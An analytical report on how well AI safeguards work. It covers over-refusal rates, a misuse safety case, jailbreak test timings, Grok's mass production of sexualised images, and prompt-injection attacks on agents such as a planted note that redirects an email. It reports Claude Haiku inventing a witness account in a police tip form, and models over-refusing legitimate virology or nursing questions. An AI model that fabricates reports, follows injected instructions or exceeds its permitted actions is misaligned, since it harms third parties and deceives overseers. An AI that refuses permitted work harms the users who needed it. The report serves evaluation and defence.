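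Testers also have to agree on which requests are harmless. Artificial Analysis avoids most disputes by starting with harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaving out subjects such as bias and manipulation. Those omissions make the score more reliable but less informative about cases where users and providers are most likely to disagree. Partial answers are also hard to classify when a test has only two labels. If a model explains the safety rules for fireworks but withholds the circuit, testers have to label the response as either a refusal or an answer.

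A provider can have people review a sample of blocked requests from live traffic and count how many were harmless. The share of all traffic that gets blocked is easier to measure, but it includes both correct and mistaken blocks.

### From test results to a safety case

Suppose a red team needs a day and a half to get each dangerous answer out of a model. Whether that is slow enough depends on how many answers a criminal needs and how much time the criminal has. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, some of them at the AI Security Institute, show how a company could work this out. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level.

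Their hypothetical company wants to show that its assistant, with safeguards, adds no more than a set amount of expected harm per year. It argues for this in three parts:

- The assistant could raise the risk above the limit in only one way, by helping novices carry out one particular kind of attack.
- The safeguards keep the risk from that kind of attack below the limit.
- The company will keep the safeguards working for as long as it offers the assistant.

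A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Most of the work goes into the second part.

The company begins with a set of harmful requests, which experts on the threat write to cover each stage of an attack in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. The team that builds the safeguards doesn't see these requests, so it can't tune the safeguards to the test. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the company can substitute safer ones, provided it trains the model to refuse those just as firmly.

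Next, red-teamers try to get the requests answered. They may reword requests, split them up or start with the easiest ones. A grader scores each result from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the same model's answer without safeguards. For each tester, the company draws a curve of the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards.

The company measures the effect of account bans separately, because constant bans would slow the main test and make its results erratic. When testers do something that would normally get them banned, they keep their account but receive a time penalty. A second team works out how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, and the company uses that time to set the penalty. The company then combines the curves and extends them beyond the period it tested.

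Finally, it converts time into expected harm. The expected harm per year is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

- *a* is the number of attempts per year.
- *D* is the expected damage from a successful attempt.
- *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to spend before they give up.
- *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*.

The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries. The company calculates *R* once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the guarded assistant. The difference is the harm the assistant adds.

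Experts estimate the success curve for an unguarded assistant from tests of what the model can do. The curve for the guarded assistant follows from

*p*_guarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unguarded(*r*/*Q*).

Here *r* is a number of requests, *Q* is the number of requests a person would make per day without safeguards, and *E*(*r*) is the time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards. With safeguards, the attacker makes the same progress but takes longer.

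### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, experts expect ten attempts a year, and each success would cause $1 billion in damage. The company will accept at most $50 million in added expected damage per year. Without safeguards, an attacker would make one request per day.

The red team spends an average of 1.5 days evading safeguards for each request it gets fulfilled. Its members would have been banned once every four requests, and getting a new account takes two days, which adds half a day per request. With one day of ordinary work and two days of evasion, each request takes three days instead of one. An attacker would therefore need 90 days to do what takes 30 without safeguards.

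| Time before giving up | Share of attackers | Success without the assistant | Success with the unguarded assistant | Success with the guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 90 days | 30% | 0.5% | 7% | 1% |
| 180 days | 10% | 3% | 16% | 4% |
| Average | | 0.45% | 4.3% | 0.7% |

The last column uses the unguarded assistant's success rates after 10, 30 and 60 days (0%, 1% and 4%). Multiplying each average by ten attempts and $1 billion gives expected damage of $45 million without the assistant, $430 million with the unguarded assistant and $70 million with the guarded one. The guarded assistant meets the limit because it adds $25 million, compared with the $385 million it would add without safeguards.

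A company can't rely on this result for long, because someone may publish a universal jailbreak after release. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose that the company keep testing and fix any problem within a month, if necessary by restricting access. In their simulation, the risk took three months to pass the limit after such a jailbreak appeared, because a novice still needs time to carry out the attack. The one-month deadline is arbitrary, and attacks that take less time to carry out would require a shorter one.

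### Where the safety case could fail

Red-teamers may not resemble real offenders. They work for pay and obey the law, while an offender may have stolen identities and months of free time. In the invented example, if offenders needed one day of evasion per request instead of two, the assistant would add about $115 million in expected damage instead of $25 million, assuming success rates change linearly between the known values. An error of this size in one measurement is fairly ordinary, and it would change the result from a clear pass to a clear failure.

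Clymer and colleagues reply that the red team should be better than the average novice. The company hires people with a record of breaking safeguards, pays bonuses for success, drops those who do much worse than their colleagues and avoids testers who own its shares. Testers can search the web and buy jailbreaks on black markets. For methods that testers can't legally try, the company relies on expert judgement. This is a reasonable answer for typical novices, but one exceptionally skilled person could publish a method that all the others then use. The company's bounty programme and continued searches for new jailbreaks are meant to catch such a method, but they may not do so in time.

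Extending the curves is even riskier. Suppose a red team fulfils 20 requests in 40 days of evasion and then stops. It may have spent two days on each request, as in the example, or 40 days finding a universal jailbreak and almost no effort after that. The average is the same, but in the second case an attacker with 180 days could use the model freely for 140 of them, and the added damage would be about $165 million.

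The full curves would show this difference, which an average would hide. Clymer and colleagues also assume that the company retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks, and more often during the test. They recommend testing continuously, partly because extending a curve is difficult. However, retraining only helps against jailbreaks the company knows about.

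Much of the remaining evidence is expert opinion, including the estimates of attempts, success rates and damage. The model also assumes that the number of attempts doesn't change when a jailbreak becomes public, although an easy method might lead more people to try. Clymer and colleagues call it a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but think it is generally better than no model. They warn against making every estimate pessimistic, because a company that keeps raising false alarms will burden itself unnecessarily. Their warning is reasonable if the company publishes a range of results and doesn't present $25 million as a precise figure.

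The method also depends on harm requiring many requests over many days. Clymer and colleagues concede that it is hard to apply where a few answers can do serious damage, as with fake nudes or encouragement of self-harm. For those harms, a provider needs direct evidence of how often its safeguards fail, because slowing users down does little to prevent the damage.

### Can mathematics prove that a classifier works?

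A red team can show that a classifier has a weakness but not that it has none. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to prove mathematically that classifiers would catch a whole region of harmful inputs. They trained three classifiers based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on toxic text.

The last step in each classifier, like Anthropic's linear probe, computes a weighted total of a long list of numbers that represent the text. Kezins and colleagues converted 10,000 toxic texts into such lists and drew a multidimensional box around them. If even the lowest-scoring corner of the box is above the threshold, the classifier must flag everything in the box.

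The calculation is easy with only two numbers, *x* and *y*. Suppose the total is 2*x* − *y*, the box runs from 1 to 3 for *x* and from 0 to 4 for *y*, and the classifier flags totals above 0. The lowest total in the box is 2 × 1 − 4 = −2, at *x* = 1 and *y* = 4, so the classifier would fail to flag some points in the box.

Every box the researchers tried had such a hole, for all three classifiers, including the Llama classifier, which labelled 98.5% of a 200-text test set correctly. A hole needn't correspond to any text a person could write, so the researchers also checked the original toxic texts. Some had harm scores as low as 0.002 to 0.070, far below the thresholds. These are real failures, but anyone could have found them by running the classifier on the texts, and any box that contains one is bound to fail the proof.

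The researchers then estimated how much of the harmful region each classifier would catch. At the thresholds that best balanced the two kinds of error, the estimates were 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Even a proof that a classifier catches everything is of little use without its false-alarm rate. Lowering BERT's threshold raised its estimate to 100%, but it then flagged 59 of 100 harmless texts in the test set instead of 6.

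The method has other serious limits, and no provider could use it today to certify a commercial guard. It covers only the classifier's last calculation, not the much larger part that converts text into numbers. It applies only to harm that resembles the sample texts, and it can't turn a hole back into a prompt that someone could fix. The boxes also fitted Llama, the largest model, badly. A single box around its toxic examples contained only 23% of new ones.

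### Scoring the companies' safety frameworks

Outsiders who can't test a safeguard can at least read what the company promises to do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve companies' published frameworks on 65 criteria, which they based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33% and the Emirati company G42 at 24%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, so unrealistic standards don't fully explain the low scores.

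The largest gap is in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. The median governance score is 20%, but a company that copied the best practices would reach 75%. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. A company that leaves these terms unmeasured could hardly write the safety case described above, which needs a numerical limit.

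These scores apply to documents and don't measure how well safeguards work. A company can score badly despite having good private practices, or score well while breaking its promises. Stelling and colleagues gave credit for having a process even if it was poor, and acknowledge that some scores were matters of judgement. They assessed an Anthropic policy that the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

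Other rankings are based on different evidence and have different results. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks from technology, also considers companies' governance and documented harms. None of the nine companies in its summer 2026 index scored above a C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

### Who does the testing

| Tester | Access | Independence |
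|---|---|---|
| The provider's own staff | Potentially everything, including the model without safeguards and records of real use | Low, since their employer wants to release the model |
| Government testers | Depends on the law or an agreement with the provider; can include unreleased models | No fee from the provider, but they may need its cooperation |
| Paid auditors | Whatever the contract allows | Limited if the provider chooses and pays them |
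| Outsiders without an agreement | The same as any customer, or full access to downloadable weights | High, unless they have other ties to the industry |

Self-assessment is unavoidable because only the provider can test every version of a model during development. The provider's staff also know where the weak points are. But a red-teamer whose shares in the company will rise if the model goes on sale has a reason to stop looking for flaws too soon.

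Government testers can bring in weapons experts and secret information that a private firm couldn't get. But their priorities may leave gaps. The AI Security Institute's work on misuse focuses on chemical, biological and cyber threats, so its tests would reveal little about fake nudes or scam emails. Governments can also work with private testers. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a test of chemistry misuse that the company Scale AI built with advice from US government experts.

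Auditors hired by a provider can get much deeper access than an ordinary customer, but they may lose the next contract if they are too strict. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the auditor and charging the provider. Auditors also need enough access to check the provider's claims. Under the EU Code, independent evaluators should be able to test the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, which no customer can do. More access brings more risk of leaks or misuse, so the British defence and security think tank RUSI (2026) has drawn up a matrix of the risks of each type of access to closed models.

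Providers can make testing difficult, even though outsiders can publish what they like. MLCommons says it left models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA out of its results because the companies prohibited testing or asked it to omit them. MLCommons also has ties to the industry. People from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have taken part in the working group behind its AILuminate benchmark, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. MLCommons hires several outside companies to write the prompts and keeps the official prompts secret, which makes it harder for any one provider to skew the results in its own favour.

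## How well do safeguards hold up in tests and in use?

Testers at Britain's AI Security Institute have bypassed the safeguards of every leading AI model they have attacked, though the best-protected models took them hours. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X needed only a short request to get the chatbot Grok to undress the person in a photo, and Grok produced millions of sexualised images.

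### Ten minutes or seven hours

Testers at the AI Security Institute act as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak counts as strong if the model's answers are nearly as accurate as those of an equally capable model without safeguards. According to the Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but the time this took an expert varied enormously.

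| Comparison | Weaker protection | Stronger protection |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Two recent models from different providers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | More than ten times as long |
| One model, two kinds of request | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| Open-weight model and well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

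The widely repeated claim that safeguards became 40 times stronger in six months comes from the first row. On the older model, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness, and the attack worked 98% of the time. On the newer one, the expert had to develop a new jailbreak, which worked 89% of the time. The Institute attributes the improvement to better safety training, monitoring while the model runs, and quicker repairs by some companies. It expects a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

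The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the change as a 40-fold improvement "between model generations". That is a generous reading of two measurements, because the Institute doesn't name the two models or say whether the same company made both. It also found a more than tenfold difference between two recent models from different providers, so part of the gap may reflect differences between companies rather than improvement over time.

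Seven hours is also only one working day, which would discourage a casual user but hardly a group that has been planning an attack for months. Once found, a universal jailbreak can be reused until the provider notices and closes the account or fixes the weakness. For an attacker who needs 50 answers, seven hours of work comes to about eight minutes per answer.

However, a successful jailbreak doesn't mean that an attack would succeed. The Institute points out that its success rates measure whether the model complied. They don't show whether the information was correct or whether a beginner could have used it.

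### Why a better model isn't a better-protected one

The AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how hard it was to trick. It tested models with attacks that people had devised in a public competition and compared each model's resistance with its score on a difficult science test. Differences in science scores accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in resistance (*R*² = 0.097).

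The Institute concludes that protection depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into building and testing safeguards, and on which products it chooses to protect. Some safeguards cover only one subject. A monitor trained to recognise requests about dangerous pathogens will not catch requests about fraud, which helps explain how one model could withstand an expert's attacks for five hours on biology but only ten minutes on another subject. Even within a protected subject, coverage was patchy, and models answered some harmful requests without a jailbreak.

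Safeguards on open-weight models are easy to remove, and the Institute cites estimates that these models trail closed ones by four to eight months. A provider that guards a dangerous ability well may therefore mainly delay unrestricted access to it. Companies and governments can use the delay to fix vulnerable software or prepare for new kinds of attack. Four months might be enough for a software company to do this, but few governments could pass a law that quickly.

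### What the Institute found in 2026

Fewer details are public about the Institute's later tests. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report from May, describes two of them. In one, testers took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model at the time. In the other, they got instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot that the newspaper agreed not to name. By then, the Institute had found major gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

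The hacking jailbreak took six hours, whereas a non-biological jailbreak took ten minutes on one model in 2025. The two results are hard to compare because they concern different models and perhaps different kinds of request, and the newspaper doesn't say whether the later jailbreak was universal. The longer time may still mean that OpenAI now protects more subjects well.

The Institute gives its findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem, so an attack that works one month may fail the next. The Institute can't order the company to fix it. Outsiders can't easily find out whether an attack still works, because the Institute shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies.

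### Who gets refused by mistake

A model can resist attack for hours because its safeguard is accurate or because the safeguard blocks nearly everything on the subject. The Institute doesn't report false refusal rates with its times, so readers can't tell which explanation applies. Anthropic's first prototype classifiers held out for two months partly because they refused so many ordinary requests.

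Waibl and colleagues found that false refusals vary considerably between products. False refusals also vary by subject. Virologists and drug developers still get them from Claude Fable 5, even though Anthropic has loosened its biology safeguards.

An average false refusal rate over all users can hide a high rate for one group. Suppose that one exchange in a thousand is professional virology, and a guard wrongly blocks half of those and nothing else. Its overall false refusal rate would be only 0.05%, but a virologist would find the product close to useless.

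Researchers at a large institute can apply for a model version with looser safeguards, but a nurse on a night shift who asks what dose of a sedative is dangerous probably can't, and may not have time to rephrase the question until the model answers. A published false refusal rate is of little use to people who write in Arabic or a less common language if the provider measured it only in English.

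The Institute suggests that subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to safeguard, because blocking them causes honest users little inconvenience. By that reasoning, a request to undress a stranger in a photo should be among the easiest to refuse.

### Three million images in eleven days

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence. It works inside X, which Musk also owns, and as a separate app and website. In December 2025, image generation and editing became available to all Grok users. Use rose sharply on 29 December, shortly after Musk announced that X users could edit any picture posted on the platform with one click, including pictures of other people.

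Many users asked Grok to show people in less clothing. The images it made included women in transparent bikinis, women wearing only dental floss or tape, and Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini with white fluid on her head. These examples and the best-known estimates of how many such images Grok made come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026).

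The campaign group randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January. It used an AI tool to identify realistic sexualised images of people. For images of children, it also checked manually that the person shown was clearly under 18. It then scaled up the results to all 4.6 million images.

| | In the sample | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
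| Sexualised images of adults or children | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 |
| Sexualised images that appear to show children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 |

The second total is based on only 101 images, so allowing for sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The count may also be too low because the manual check left out teenagers who could have passed for adults.

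The definition of "sexualised" matters more. The researchers counted a realistic image if it showed a sexual pose or situation, sexual fluids, or a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes. Some of the images of children are probably illegal almost everywhere, while others may be legal in many countries. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, a claim the sample cannot support.

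The researchers didn't have the prompts or the original photos, so they couldn't tell how many of the three million images were made without consent. In any given case, the person may have agreed, the original may already have been sexualised, or Grok may have invented the person.

A separate analysis by The New York Times (2026) supports the general scale, conservatively estimating that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. Its figure is lower partly because it left out men and children. Even on this estimate, Grok was making well over 100,000 such images a day.

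### What xAI changed

On 9 January X limited the feature to paying users. This probably reduced the number of images, but paying users could still undress people in images, and Grok's website reportedly still offered this for free (Futurism, 2026). Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok that month.

On 14 January X added technical restrictions on edits that undress people, but the standalone Grok app reportedly still made such edits to images of real people afterwards, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

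In June, WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of well-known women, as reported in International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). By then, the victims had been waiting for five months. xAI removed the links that the magazine had uncovered. A filter on new requests does not remove existing images, so the company would have had to search what Grok had already made.

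The company says the people who made such images deliberately broke its terms and worked hard to get round its safeguards. *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) quotes its statement that it "acted promptly" to tighten protections and keeps adjusting them as abusers change tactics. The company has also sued users whom it accuses of making abuse images and nonconsensual explicit images.

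### The investigations so far

Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. Three weeks later it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The investigation therefore covers X, where the images spread, but not the standalone Grok app, which reportedly kept undressing people in images for longer. In February Ofcom announced that its staff would test X and Grok over two months using their own accounts and devices.

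On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, which includes intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that it had found a gap in X's age checks that sometimes let unverified accounts reach pornography. The gap was not directly connected to the reports about Grok that started the case. X closed the gap at once, and Ofcom set aside the duties to protect children without making findings on them.

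Narrowing the case may speed it up, but after nearly eleven months Ofcom hasn't issued even a provisional decision. It aims to publish another update before the end of 2026.

The EU is using the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, because the AI Act's ban on such image tools took effect only this month. Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create. On 26 January the European Commission began examining whether X had done this before building Grok into its service in the EU (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It had not reached a decision by early December.

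The Commission has X's three annual risk reports to work with. Vergnolle read them and found that none mentions Grok as a possible risk. One classifies the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". A platform that is allowed to choose which features it assesses can leave out the most dangerous one.

Data protection authorities in Ireland and Britain opened their own cases in February. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026) explains that the authorities treat a fake nude of a real person as a possible misuse of that person's data. Ireland's regulator is investigating whether X had a legal basis for using the photos, built data protection into the product and assessed the risks beforehand. This approach could cover images that someone makes but never shares, which rules about platform posts usually don't.

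Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies on 23 November under consumer protection laws. Virginia argues that the companies misled people about their safeguards, including the restrictions announced in January, and seeks $2,500 for each wilful violation (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI*, 2026). Oregon also alleges that the companies hid known risks and engaged in "unconscionable" practices. These additional claims could matter because a case based only on false promises would be hard to bring against a company that had made none.

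### Was the technology missing?

Virginia's complaint alleges that xAI deliberately removed standard safeguards to attract users. According to the complaint, Grok's published standing instructions included "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean someone is underage. The company advertised a "spicy mode", while most major competitors had designed their products not to make sexualised images. Vergnolle adds that Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

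Much of this is still allegation, as no court has ruled on the two states' claims, and both complaints draw heavily on press reports. The company's explanation is also partly right, since AsiaOne reports that the Virginia complaint itself describes users openly trading jailbreaks for Grok.

But jailbreaks are a poor explanation for the scale. If 65% of a random sample is sexualised, it's hard to believe that most of the people responsible were skilled at defeating safeguards. More likely, the product allowed most of what they asked for.

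The campaign group's own method suggests how much a simple filter could have done. Its AI tool for detecting sexualised images had an F1 score of 95%, a measure that combines how many such images a tool finds with how often its flags are right. Suppose that the tool missed 5% of sexualised images and that 5% of its flags were wrong, which would give that score. If xAI had run it on every image before posting, the result would have been roughly this:

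- Sexualised images posted: 5% of 3 million = 150,000 instead of 3 million
- Harmless images blocked: 150,000 of the other 1.6 million, or about 9%

A filter like this would have stopped 95% of the sexualised images. It would also have blocked many harmless requests, such as those for pictures of wrestlers or marble statues, and determined users would have learned to get around some of it. But a nonprofit had the necessary tool within two weeks of the events, and xAI, as an AI developer, should have been able to do the same.

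Better technology would still have helped with the rest. No detector can tell from a photo whether the person in it has consented, and even people find it difficult to judge whether someone is 17 or 19. Image models can also combine harmless elements into an illegal image. Some images would therefore have got through any safeguard, but a company can avoid many of these problems with a stricter rule, such as refusing to remove clothes from anyone in an uploaded photo. Some adults could then no longer edit pictures of themselves this way.

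The order of xAI's changes also suggests that its failure to prevent most of these images was a choice about what to allow, although technical limits partly explain why it didn't prevent all of them. xAI first required payment for the feature, then restricted what it could do five days later. The technology needed for those restrictions probably already existed when xAI introduced the payment requirement.

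### What a strong result in one subject can't show

The jailbreak tests and the Grok case involve different companies as well as different harms, so comparing them can't show whether Grok failed because nobody has good safeguards for images or because xAI didn't use them. The Institute's comparison is better evidence because it tested both kinds of request on the same model. The expert needed five hours to get past the safeguards for biology requests, but only ten minutes for requests unrelated to biology. A customer who learns that a model withstood experts for hours should therefore ask which subject they tested.

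For fake nudes, the share of ordinary requests that produce a harmful image is a more informative measure of protection than the hours an expert needs to get past the safeguards, because a classmate needs only one picture. Testers have to measure that share on the product people use, including its app and website.

The researchers could count the images on X because Grok posted them publicly. In a private app, only the provider would have the images to count.

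## Do a provider's safeguards still work when the model is part of an agent?

The safeguards still work, but they cover less of what can go wrong. If a customer emails the kitchenware shop to ask for nerve agent instructions, the model's trained refusals and any classifiers the provider runs on its programming interface still apply. But the shop's agent also pays refunds, reads messages from strangers and works through tasks with many steps. A safeguard that looks for harmful text in a conversation can miss harm in any of these activities.

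### A false tip to the police

*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that on 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police site, where the model filled in a form for tips about an unsolved murder. It wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and said it recalled someone matching the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description and the model had seen nobody.

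Anthropic had forbidden Claude to log in, open accounts, give out personal data, buy things or send anything destructive. But its instructions didn't rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The false tip was marked as spam and never went to investigators.

Nobody had attacked the model, and the tip contained little that a guard classifier would flag, because a real witness or a crime novelist might write the same words. The tip did harm because it was false and went to the police, and a classifier that receives only the text can't check either fact.

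Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That is fair, but Anthropic deserves little credit, because the tip had gone to spam long before the company noticed. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour, but a business whose agent needs the internet can't do the same.

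The shop's agent could make a similar mistake by refunding the wrong person. To pay a refund, the model returns a short tool request containing an order number, an amount and an account. A request with the wrong account looks the same as a correct one. A program could catch the error by comparing the account with the original payment, but the shop has that record and the provider doesn't.

Providers can check some actions without such records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment before the tool call runs, then ends the task and alerts a human. An escape attempt is suspicious whoever the customer is, while whether a $40 refund is suspicious depends on the customer.

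### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

A chatbot gets most of its text from the person using it. An agent also reads emails, web pages, calendar entries and customer records, and outsiders can add text to many of these. They can hide instructions in that text to redirect the agent, which is called prompt injection. In 2025 the security group Aim Labs showed that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's data without the user doing anything.

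Dingeto and Leeney (2026), in *AgentRedBench*, measured how often such attacks work. Both researchers work at StackOne, a company that connects agents to business software. They built imitations of 24 services, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, and wrote 215 scenarios in which an honest user asks for something legitimate. Each test runs as follows:

1. An AI model writes a new piece of attack text, and a program plants it where the agent will read it, such as in a customer record.
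2. The agent carries out the user's request with its usual tools.
3. The same AI model that wrote the attack text reads the log and judges whether the attack worked.
4. If it failed, the attacker can revise the text and try again, up to five attempts in all.

In one scenario, the user asks the agent to email a summary to the owner of a customer account. In a planted note, the attacker claims that such summaries now go to a different address, and the agent sends the summary there. Other attacks change what the agent writes to the right person or insert a link into its reply to the user.

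| Target model, with no guard | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.1% |
| Three GPT-5.4 models | 63.7% to 72.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 78.6% to 81.4% |

About 65% of the successful attacks worked on the first attempt.

These figures overstate the everyday risk. Dingeto and Leeney started with 1,731 scenarios, kept only those in which an attack had at least partly worked on Haiku, and included partial successes in the percentages. They therefore treat the percentages as upper limits and put more weight on the ranking of the models.

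The selection also distorts the ranking. The scenarios were chosen because Haiku failed them, so the 47-point gap between the two Claude models is probably too large. Sonnet's lead over the OpenAI and Google models is more believable, since the scenarios weren't chosen for those models' failures.

### Ranking the instructions

Providers can train a model to give some sources of instructions more authority than others. The best-known method is the Instruction Hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2024. The system prompt, usually written by the agent builder, outranks the user's messages, which outrank anything a tool returns. Providers generally place their own policies above all three. The model is trained on examples of conflicts between these sources and learns to follow the higher-ranked one. A web page that tells the agent to forget its instructions should then have no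 effect. Dingeto and Leeney note that leading models already resist such blunt commands reasonably well.

Their own attacks don't contradict anyone's instructions. When the user asks the agent to send a summary to the account owner but gives no address, the planted note supplies one. The agent can use that address without disobeying any instruction. A ranking helps a model decide whom to obey when instructions conflict, but it doesn't help it determine which address is genuine.

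Two other kinds of attack in the benchmark fit this explanation. In both, the user had set an explicit limit, such as updating only an item's description, and the attack could succeed only if the agent went beyond it. These attacks worked no more than 2% of the time on any model. Exact instructions are therefore a defence that takes little effort, though nobody can foresee every case. For example, Anthropic gave Haiku five prohibitions before the police tip, and none of them covered forms.

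Ranking sources is even harder for the kitchenware shop, because a customer's email is outside text but also a request the agent is supposed to act on. The agent should respond to "my saucepan arrived broken" and disregard "pay the refund to my cousin's card". Both sentences come from the same email, so ranking sources can't separate them, and the shop needs a rule about where refunds may go.

### Guards trained on chat

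A guard could also screen each tool result before the agent reads it. Dingeto and Leeney tested four freely available guards this way on 133 attacks. Meta's PromptGuard 2, which is designed to detect prompt injection, caught none. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 caught no more than 1.5%. A guard from Protect AI caught 9.8%, but it flagged a larger share of harmless tool results, 13.6%.

None of the four had been trained on attacks hidden in tool results. Llama Guard looks for content such as hate speech or help with weapons, and a note about a new email address contains neither. Its failure is weak evidence of how well it does its intended job, but a builder would be badly mistaken to assume that such a guard covers prompt injection.

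Dingeto and Leeney then trained their own guard, AgentRedGuard, on 660 attack texts and 3,070 harmless ones. It is small enough to check a tool result in about 39 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. It caught 99.2% of the 133 attacks and flagged none of 110 realistic harmless results.

The guard did less well in complete runs. The researchers replayed attacks that had already worked against three models, and 86% to 88% succeeded again without the guard, compared with 10% to 11% with it. This result is more useful to a builder because it measures whether the agent did what the attacker wanted.

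Even that figure may be optimistic. The guard was trained on attacks written by Claude models, and it caught a smaller share of those written by GPT-5.4-mini (85.5%) and Gemini 3 Flash (90.0%). It also relies on surface signs that recur in the attacks, such as notices made to look like audit-log entries. The replayed attacks dated from before the guard was in place, so the attacker could not adapt to it. A real attacker could download AgentRedGuard, which is public, and reword a message until it passed.

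There were no false alarms among the 110 harmless results, but with so small a sample, the true rate could still be as high as 2.7%. If the shop's agent reads 200 emails and order records a day, that rate would mean about five false alarms daily.

### Harmful text inside ordinary tasks

Sometimes a harmless task involves harmful material. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on every combination of 1,357 harmful passages and nine ordinary tasks, such as translating, summarising and polishing a text. An AI model without safety training wrote the passages, which covered ten categories, including hate, violence and self-harm.

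For each passage, GPT-5.2 produced harmful output in an average of 3.2 of the nine tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro in 3.5. The older GPT-4 Turbo did so in 1.9, and a small Llama 3 model in 0.2, so newer models weren't reliably safer. Translation was the riskiest task, with harmful output 51% of the time across all the models, compared with 7% for writing something new on the passage's topic.

Chu and colleagues also tested whether guards would stop the harmful material. They took 94 hateful passages, placed each among three harmless texts from news sites and asked for a translation. They then repeated the test with the guard checking the input in pieces of at most 300 words. For GPT-5.2, people judged this share of the responses to be harmful:

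| Guard | Passage alone | Among news texts | Among news texts, checked in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 5.3% | 89.4% | 34.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0% | 95.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 75.5% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 0% | 5.3% | 1.1% |

The Llama Guards could detect the passages on their own but missed them when they were surrounded by other text, much as Google's averaging probe missed attacks in very long inputs. An agent that reads whole web pages will often give a guard this kind of mixed text.

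Checking text in pieces helps a great deal, but each piece is another chance for a false alarm. If a guard wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it will flag about 5% of harmless web pages that are split into ten pieces (1 − 0.995¹⁰).

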